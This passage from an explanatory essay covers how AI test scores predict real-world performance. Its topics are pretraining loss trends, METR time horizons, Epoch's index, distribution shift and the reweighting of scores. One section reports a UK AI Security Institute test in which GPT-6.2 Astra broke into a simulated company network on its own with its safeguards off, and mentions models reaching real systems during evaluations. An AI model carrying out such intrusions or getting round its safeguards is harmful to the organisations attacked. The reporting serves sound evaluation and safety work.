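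METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the record against release dates. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier line by nine months from February would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, whereas the later line gives 0.117.

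The factor of seven depends on how the analyst fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from about four to ten. The earlier record was also uneven. GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 from GPT-3.5, more than three years' worth of decline at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

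Part of the pattern could come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's total error is spread over fewer tokens, and its loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00. Without a correction, this would hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the later fall in loss look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that explanation, though he notes that OpenAI's test data were limited.

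If the acceleration is real, it could have come from more computation or from better methods. With Kaplan's 2020 exponent for computation, 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much computation, and more if part of the loss is irreducible. This is only a rough estimate, because the exponent comes from other text and older methods. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that both causes contributed. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had spare computation to use. gw offers this as the default explanation that alternatives must improve on, without claiming to know that it is true.

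Improved methods can move the curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could reach the same performance with about 1/44 of the computation needed in 2019. The runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the factors may not hold for large models. In the scaling law, N and D are only the numbers of parameters and tokens, so better text changes B or β, or both, while D stays the same.

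METR's slope against time is less fundamental than a scaling exponent because it combines how much computation OpenAI bought, what its researchers discovered and when it chose to release models. It resembles the old form factor i, which included everything that slowed a projectile except its weight and diameter. The slope of 0.022 was a fair description of OpenAI's pretraining from 2022 to 2025, but it did not show what would happen once the company trained differently. None of these writers makes the comparison with ballistics, but the drag curve of the M864, the shell with the burning base unit, lacked a variable in the same way.

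Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their values are not comparable.

A small difference in slope now changes forecasts considerably. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

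### From loss to scores on particular tasks

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a forecast of loss is useful to most people only if it also predicts what the model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value on OpenAI's graph.

Scores on multi-step tasks are hard to predict partly because the chances of failure at each step compound. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 95% it completes it 60% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore produces almost no change in the score at first and then a rapid rise. An evaluator who has only small models sees scores near zero and has little to fit a curve to.

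In the 2025 paper *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed earlier results for 46 tasks to see how often such predictions work. They found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a predictable trend as loss fell. On the other tasks, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also make a predictable task unpredictable.

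The results came from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, which had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Gadre's group had predicted the average error over a group of tasks, with the formula

average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. For two larger models they predicted this average well, from runs that used a twentieth of the computation. The two studies are compatible, because irregularities on single tasks partly cancel in an average. A hospital that wants to know whether the next model will read its discharge letters correctly would still need a prediction for that task.

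Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple replied more directly in December 2025. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* predicts scores from computation without first predicting loss. They found that if every model has the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular tests. Predicting loss first and then scores did worse, because the errors of the two steps add up. Their largest model had 17 billion parameters. The study answers part of Lourie's objection by showing that some of the irregularity came from the method of prediction, but it held fixed a ratio that developers often change.

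All of these studies concern pretraining, but developers then also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Most of the 22-point difference must have come from something that the loss does not measure, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

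### Common scales for models and tasks

That index belongs to a family of methods that estimate a model's ability from test results rather than from how it was trained. The simplest version, described earlier, gives each model one ability score and each task one difficulty rating. It predicts well if tasks differ mainly in how hard they are. But a model may be excellent at arithmetic and poor at recalling obscure facts, and a single score cannot represent both.

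Lexin Zhou and colleagues presented a system called ADeLe in their 2025 paper *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe describes each task on 18 scales, covering kinds of reasoning and knowledge and features such as the task's length. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much of each quality a task demands, with 0 meaning none. The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 test suites this way and gave them to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

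To predict whether a model will succeed on an untried question, a program compares the question's 18 ratings with the model's results on questions with other ratings. Suppose a model almost always succeeds on questions that need level 2 knowledge and level 4 logic, but usually fails on those that need level 4 knowledge. The program should predict failure on a question that needs level 4 knowledge and level 1 logic, even though the question's average demand is low. Keeping the ratings separate is like recording both the yaw and the speed of every shot, which makes it possible to tell which of the two made the result worse.

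Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure has to be judged against each model's success rate, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. ADeLe also beat two rival methods that predicted from the wording of the question, which is a better sign of its predictive value. Its advantage was largest when the researchers held back whole tasks or test suites from the data used for fitting. Its predictions were still less accurate on this unfamiliar material than on familiar material, and the method assumes that the 18 scales include whatever makes a new task difficult.

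The research group Epoch AI instead combines results from many test suites into a single score for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It uses the formula for ability and difficulty given earlier, with an added slope for each suite, so that some suites separate models more sharply than others. A model does not need results from every suite, because the calculation can place two suites on one scale if they share some models. It can therefore compare GPT-4 with models for which GPT-4's tests have become too easy. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

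Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of models that held the record when they came out. The record rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024. The older line would reach about 146 in November 2026, a score that OpenAI's o3 had already exceeded in April 2025.

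Epoch fitted the newer line on data from 1 September 2026, when the latest record holder was Claude Fable 5, released in June. The line predicted a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174, about six points above the prediction and just inside the interval. In mid-August the record had been two points below the line.

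This comparison is inexact because Epoch's scores change as results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while the October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), gives it 166. If scores at the top of the scale have risen by two points since September, Fable 5.2's result would be about 172 on the scale used for the forecast, well within the interval.

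Lee's figures also show that an overall score can hide differences between fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, and Lee gives it a record 170 for mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A company that used the overall index to choose between them for writing software would have picked the weaker model for that work.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to part of the history of four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted the rest. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. Testing curves on held-back data can establish that a trend has changed, but it can't reveal future changes in training methods.

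The overall line may also hide several trends. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) separated the scores by developer and found that OpenAI's began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic began later. If so, each company's scores accelerated once, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate Anthropic's recent slope as though it would keep steepening. nostalgebraist acknowledges that the data are sparse.

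Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index shows a break in 2026 to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem, so test scores could keep rising while pretraining loss barely moved.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress is independent of loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch's index at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the record for such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov calculated the loss on code, web text or other material. On this evidence, a forecaster who knew every future model's exact loss would still miss about half of the improvement. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the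 leading companies' private models.

### Time horizons

METR wanted a measure whose units people could understand, and chose the time that a task takes a skilled person. emptysqua.re, in a review of METR's work, gives the example of speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR has people do the tasks, records their times, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

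P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(ln h − ln t)))

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and s are the fitted coefficients. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope s determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take a person 15 minutes, ten that take an hour and ten that take four hours, and completes eight, five and two of them. The curve fits these results exactly with h = 60 minutes and s = 1. It predicts a 33% chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours. The 80% time horizon is 15 minutes, and a user who needed 99% reliability could expect it only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. A time horizon of one hour therefore doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for an hour, or that it takes an hour to do the task.

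In 2025 METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which put the 50% horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasts extrapolated from that trend were soon too low. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* lists four models from 2025 that reached the predicted horizon one to three months early. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

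Small changes in a doubling time have large effects on a forecast. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold, and one that doubles every 3.5 months grows 116-fold. According to *AGI Progress Journal*, an update in February 2026 shortened METR's doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 to 123 days, which raises the two-year growth factor from about 21 to 62. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, it extrapolated the trend only six months ahead to judge whether further development would be dangerous. It chose an aggressive extrapolation and warned that it could not exclude a significant break in the trend.

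The tests are also too easy to measure the latest models precisely. In February 2026 METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because the model succeeded at most of the tasks, and a curve's midpoint is hard to estimate when nearly all the data lie on one side of it. With s = 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours should complete 83% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 80 hours should complete 91%. In a test of ten such tasks, the expected difference is less than one completed task. Ballisticians have the same difficulty estimating C_D2 from shots that all flew nearly straight.

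Adding longer tasks would help more than adding short ones, but somebody has to spend days doing each long one to establish its length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November, capabilities were rising and becoming harder to measure.

### Do time horizons carry over to other tasks?

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, and a program can check the result. In July 2025 Kwa compared nine sets of tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* For software, mathematics and science questions, horizons were mostly between 50 minutes and a few hours and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The growth rate transferred between these kinds of task much better than the horizon itself did. (Self-driving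 cars, which Kwa also included, improved more slowly.)

The 50% horizon also depends on how success is defined, even when the task stays the same. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reports that software maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, this stricter standard shortened the 50% horizon from 50 minutes to 8.

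The same post disputes METR's trend line for those reviews. METR drew a gentle upward slope through the share of changes that maintainers would accept. The post argues that the data fit a single step upward in late 2024 at least as well, with no visible improvement after early 2025. The slope predicts further gains with each new model, while the step predicts none until another step occurs. The reviews cover too few models to settle the matter, and they do not include the much stronger models released later in 2026.

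Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broadest criticism. It uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI models doing research work inside the companies. Naam compared the 80% horizons from those figures with the horizons implied by the same models' scores on Epoch's index. The implied horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models of September 2026, extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' own figures work out at about 12 and 9 minutes.

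These ratios combine several errors. Naam obtained the 26.7 hours by converting a fitted score on Epoch's index into a fitted time horizon, not from a METR measurement, so any error in either fit or in the conversion becomes part of the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the measured success rate whatever the model's ability. But such problems would have to account for a factor of more than 30 to explain the whole gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives further evidence of a gap, since neither of the models at the top of Epoch's index met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

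## From test score to performance in use: different tasks, users and surroundings

Two changes could produce a gap like the one Naam found between test results and work inside AI companies. The companies' tasks may be harder on average than the test tasks, while the model does equally well on any given kind of task in both places. Or the model may do worse at the companies on the same kind of task, because the instructions are vaguer, the tools are different or a stricter person judges the result.

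Statisticians call a change in the mix of tasks covariate shift. A covariate is any recorded feature of an input, such as a task's length. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes for a given input, stays the same. In conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes. An evaluator can correct for covariate shift with arithmetic but needs new measurements for conditional shift, though people often call both "distribution shift" without distinguishing them.

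### Reweighting a test score

Suppose a test suite consists of 80% short tasks and 20% long ones, and a model solves 95% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones. Its score is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50% = 86%

A workplace gives the same model 30% short tasks and 70% long ones. If the success rate for each length carries over, the model will solve

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 50% = 63.5%

The general formula is

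predicted score = Σ_k q_k·s_k

where q_k is the share of tasks of kind k in deployment and s_k is the model's success rate on that kind in the test. An equivalent method multiplies each test result by q_k/p_k, where p_k is the share of that kind in the test suite, and averages the products. In the example, each short task counts 0.375 times and each long task 3.5 times. This version also works for inputs with too many features to sort into a few groups, if the evaluator can estimate how much more common each input is in deployment than in the test.

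Reweighting makes the result less precise. With 100 test tasks, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the score of 86%, but about 8 points for the prediction of 63.5%, because the prediction depends mostly on 20 long tasks. If the suite contained no long tasks, p_k would be zero and the weight would be infinite. Ulichney and Coston therefore assume that the ratio stays below some finite limit. The equivalent in ballistics is a requirement to stay inside the tested range.

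The formula also assumes that the success rates stay the same. Suppose the workplace's staff write less careful instructions than the testers did, so that the model solves only 80% of their short tasks. The result is then

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 50% = 59%

Reweighting the test results could not have shown this, because every short task in the test data has a 95% chance of success. An analyst who saw the 59% afterwards could still reproduce it from the test results by assuming that 20% of the workplace's tasks are short. That false share would be a fitting factor in the ballistic sense. An employer who relied on it and gave the model only short tasks would wrongly expect it to solve 95% of them.

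A change in the mix of tasks is also easier to detect than a change in the success rate. Without checking any of the model's work, someone could sort 200 of the workplace's tasks by length and estimate the share of short tasks to within about 3 points. An error of that size changes the predicted score by only 1.5 points. To find the lower success rate, someone has to judge the model's output on real tasks. A hundred short tasks would be enough, since the measured 80% would have a standard error of 4 points. Ulichney and Coston note that before deployment, when evaluators have test results and a sample of inputs from the new setting but no outcomes from it, they cannot directly test whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

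The direction of the error depends on what people use the model for. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to explain a common bias. The bridge has equal numbers of 2 m and 8 m spans, and the long spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 m, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 m. Similarly, users run into the weak areas of an AI model more often than they would expect from counting those areas. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 m and 4 m, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans gives this as a reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

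The bridge argument is theoretical, and it assumes that the test counts every span equally while users cover the whole bridge. A test suite sampled from real use would not have this bias. Gans points out that users who know where the weak areas are can also avoid them. If the workplace kept its long tasks for people, the model's success rate would rise above the test score, provided its success rate on short tasks did not fall.

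### Differences that nobody recorded

Whether a change looks like covariate or conditional shift depends partly on what the evaluator records. Suppose 80% of the long tasks in the test suite have clear instructions and 20% have vague ones. The model solves 60% of the clear tasks and 10% of the vague ones, so it solves 50% of the long tasks overall. At the workplace, half the long tasks are vague, so it solves only 35% of them. An evaluator who recorded only length would predict the same 63.5% as before, but with short tasks still at 95%, the true figure is 53%. To that evaluator, the model seems to have become worse at long tasks. If the evaluator recorded clarity as well as length, the change would again be covariate shift, which reweighting can correct.

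Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this problem for text. Some relevant facts are outside the text, such as who wrote it. Others are in the text, but disappear when a program converts the text into numbers. Standard corrections adjust only for the features that remain, and the resulting estimates of performance can be too optimistic. Lin and colleagues limit the possible error with the bound

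(error)² ≤ ρ²·C_Y²·C_D²·σ²·ν²

The evaluator can calculate σ² and ν² from the data. σ² measures how poorly the recorded features predict the model's losses, and ν² measures how uneven the weights are. The other three quantities describe the omitted features. C_Y is their effect on performance, C_D is their effect on the weights, and ρ is how closely the two effects go together. If any of these three is zero, the omission does no harm. Vague instructions matter in the example because they both lower success and are more common at the workplace. The evaluator cannot calculate C_Y, C_D or ρ without the missing features, so the quality of the bound depends on choosing plausible values for them, using the recorded features as a guide.

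Sometimes the outcomes are missing too. In an example from Mukundan and colleagues, an employer sees the job performance only of applicants it hired, so it cannot assume that its findings apply to those it rejected. Hospitals similarly learn the true diagnosis mainly for patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston correct for this by dividing each known result by its chance of being known. If a hospital tests 90% of the patients who look seriously ill and 30% of the others, a result from the second group counts three times as much as one from the first. This works only if, among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome. In experiments with intensive-care records, estimates that corrected for both the missing outcomes and the change of population followed the true error more closely than estimates that corrected for only one.

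The omission is more serious when the tests never measured the property that matters in deployment. Mansouri and Arai (2026) simulated this case in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. They calibrated prediction intervals on a measured property so that about 95% would contain the true value, and 94.98% did. They then used the same intervals for a related property that the tests had not measured, and only 10.07% contained the true value. When they calibrated the intervals on that second property instead, 94.42% did.

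Better measurement of the first property cannot solve this, as a simple example shows. Suppose a product is acceptable if m + g·h is above zero, where the tests measure m perfectly, h is an unmeasured quantity between −1 and 1, and g is the weight on h. With g = 0.5, a product with m = 0.8 is certain to be acceptable, because its total is at least 0.3. A product with m = 0.2 could have a total anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, so the tests cannot show whether it is acceptable. Mansouri and Arai's simulation has more dimensions but works similarly. In it, perfect test results were enough to decide whether a candidate was acceptable for every candidate at g = 0, for 69.9% at g = 0.5 and for 45.4% at g = 1.

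Mansouri and Arai chose how far the deployment property departed from the measured one, so the fall to 10.07% does not estimate how badly AI tests transfer. Their real data come from chemistry and materials science. In the JARVIS materials database, they used predictions of a material's formation energy to decide whether its band gap was above a threshold. This gave wrong decisions for 20.3% of the materials. A more cautious rule cut the errors to 0.128%, but it settled only 2.46% of the cases from the existing evidence and referred the rest for band gap measurement. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from measuring the band gap itself.

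### Test questions that age

Even a well-chosen test suite describes a particular period. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) collected 12 datasets of dated questions, including patents, medical papers, court cases and news, and tested 19 openly available models on them. For each model and dataset, they grouped the scores by the age of the material, then used only the scores up to a chosen past date to predict the score on material from the next year or month.

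Averaging over all past material, the usual practice, did poorly. Using only the most recent year's score reduced the average prediction error by about a third, and using only the most recent month's reduced it by about a fifth. On a separate programming benchmark with new problems every month, the reduction was 45.1%. Forecasting methods that extend the trend did even better on the monthly data.

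Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations on newer scientific papers but better at answering questions on newer news stories, so an evaluator cannot apply a standard discount for age. The study also does not separate the two kinds of shift. In patent classification, for example, a growing share of battery patents would change the mix of inputs, while a redefined category would change the correct answer for the same patent. Reweighting the old test could correct for the growing share of battery patents if the test contained enough of them, but it could not correct for the redefinition.

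Thomas and colleagues trace part of the problem to the text used for training. They trained small models separately on each year's web pages and tested each one on every other year. The models did best on text from nearby years. Their performance fell more on later text than on earlier text, and deployment always means moving to later text.

Shuffling data can hide a shift without correcting it. Thomas and colleagues recall an early competition to read handwritten digits, where Census workers had written the training examples and high-school students had written the official test. Systems with less than 1% error on held-back examples from the Census workers did much worse on the students' writing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later mixed the two groups to make MNIST, a dataset that researchers used for decades. Mixing them was sensible for comparing learning methods, but it removed the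 comparison between the two groups of writers, which had revealed the drop in accuracy.

### Real users, stricter judges and repeated attempts

Most test suites give a complete question directly to the model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues measured what happens when a member of the public has to describe the problem to the model. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to name the likely condition and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever method they would normally use, such as a search engine.

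When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In the conversations, users left out symptoms and sometimes failed to pick up a correct suggestion from the model.

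The scenarios were the same in both conditions, so the drop reflects a change in the chance of a correct answer on a given case, not a different mix of cases. The researchers tried having another language model play the patient, which would be an inexpensive way to test for such a drop, but the simulated patients did better than the human participants. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also acting out an illness they did not have. The size of the drop may therefore differ for today's models, but measuring it still requires a test that includes the user.

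The standard of success can change even if the tasks, model and output stay the same. Software maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes for METR would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected some human-written changes that projects had accepted, so METR had to allow for disagreement between reviewers. The models also had no chance to respond to criticism, which a human programmer would normally get.

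An earlier METR study, from August 2025, examined the faults in such code. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects and passed the maintainers' automatic tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the passing changes that reviewers examined was ready to use. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor formatting. Repairing a passing change took about 26 minutes on average. The success rate is therefore close to 0% for maintainers who want to accept changes without editing them, but 38% may be nearer the relevant figure for those willing to spend half an hour on a change that would otherwise take a programmer several hours. Maintainers cannot work out their own figure from the automatic results alone, but a reviewer could estimate it roughly by grading a few dozen changes by the project's own rules.

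Users may also need a model to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted as solved only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

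The score on a single try is not enough to predict how large this drop will be. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt will get a question right four times in a row 88.5% of the time and 16 times in a row 61% of the time. If it instead always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the rest right, both figures are 97%. An accounts department that processes 1,000 invoices a day should expect about 30 errors either way, but if the errors always fall on the same kind of invoice, the department can have a person handle that kind.

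In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a business that only handles text should expect fewer failures than the overall score suggests. The test also exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts to find weak spots. They included an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models failed on it at least once in four tries, and a failure had to look absurd to a person.

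### A simulated company network

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test result with unusually clear conditions. Its researchers had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to find out whether AI models could break in without human help. Unlike many such exercises, the network had no deliberately planted way in, and its design had gone through a security review. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and the control, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

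The task was easier than a real attack on a company by a member of the public would be, because the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the researchers had intended. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its summary that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment.

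The result predicts further runs under the same conditions quite well. If the true success rate were below 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. But all 12 runs used the same network, so this confidence applies only to Zero Energy.

The result is also good evidence of a difference between models. Assuming GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, as a control should, the setup error alone did not make the task easy. The gap between models was smaller in an earlier comparison by the AI Security Institute, which used an older simulated network with 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

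It is much harder to estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a company with a competent security team. The rate would presumably be lower, but reweighting cannot estimate it, because the AI Security Institute has no runs with defenders to weight more heavily. Runs on the older networks would not help, because an earlier institute report says those networks also lacked active defenders and defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The M864 firings had the same weakness, since they all took place at one site in one month.

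Because the safeguards were turned off, the result probably overstates the danger from an ordinary OpenAI customer, but the test was more realistic for an attacker who had stolen the model or found a way round its safeguards.

A success rate in a simulation does not predict the number of real attacks, which also depends on how many people want to attack, what access they have and how quickly companies fix their software. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was before the Zero Energy result, and such a rise may still come. Martin also reported that models from four companies had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, so the ability is not confined to simulations.

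Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded before a better estimate was available. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the progress of leading models as a change in the risk for all organisations, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. This is a reasonable use of the result. An organisation deciding whether to strengthen its defences mainly needs to know whether such an attack has become possible and cheap, and 12 successes on a hardened network are good evidence that it has. An insurer setting a premium would need the success rate against defended networks, which is still unknown.

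### Can tests at least rank models correctly?

Many people consult test scores only to choose between models. They could accept that every model will do worse in deployment than on the test and still expect the best model on the test to be the best in deployment. If a change in conditions lowers every model's score by 10 points, the order stays the same.

There is good evidence that the ranking of models can hold even when their scores change. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. In part of their data, Thomas and colleagues found that the latest month's score predicted the next month's score better than a long average did, but was no better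 for choosing the best model. They explain that all the models shared many of the errors in the long average, so correcting those errors left the ranking unchanged.

Rankings are safest when one model is better at every kind of task, because then no change in the mix of tasks can reverse the order. Otherwise, the order can depend on the mix. If a second model solves 85% of short tasks and 65% of long ones, it scores 81% on the original test suite, below the first model's 86%. At the workplace, where 70% of tasks are long, the second model solves 71% and the first 63.5%. The second model leads whenever fewer than 60% of the tasks are short.

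Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, concludes that providers should report scores separately for each category of task, so that each organisation can reweight them for its own work. In Gans's model, performance in deployment is worse than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Two organisations could therefore correctly choose different models from the same scores. Separate scores would not help with conditional shift, though. If staff write vaguer instructions than the testers did, and one model copes with vagueness better than another, the models' ranking can change within every category.

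Thomas and colleagues found reversals in practice, with some pairs of models changing places from one period to another, including large and small versions of the same model. With yearly data, taking account of dates roughly halved how often they chose a model that turned out to be more than 2 points worse than the best one. In Mansouri and Arai's simulation, the model with the smallest test error was never the one that settled the most deployment decisions. However, these were also different models in 72% of the control runs, where all the models had equal noise, which weakens the result.

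A test that is too easy can also rank models poorly, because their scores are nearly the same. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer among several tries, twelve leading models from three companies scored between 98.5% and 100%. When they required consistent success, the same models scored between 18.6% and 92.4%.

A correct ranking is not enough for someone deciding whether to use a model at all. A health service could have tested the three models Bean and colleagues studied on the full scenarios, ranked them correctly and recommended the top one to the public. But participants who used any of the three did no better than those who looked after themselves in the usual way, and the service would also have needed a trial with patients and a control group to find this out.

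## Predicting how often a model will misbehave after release

Developers can avoid much of the mismatch between test prompts and real requests by testing a new model on requests that people have already made. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with conversations from ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

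1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another AI model, the grader, label each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate.
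5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

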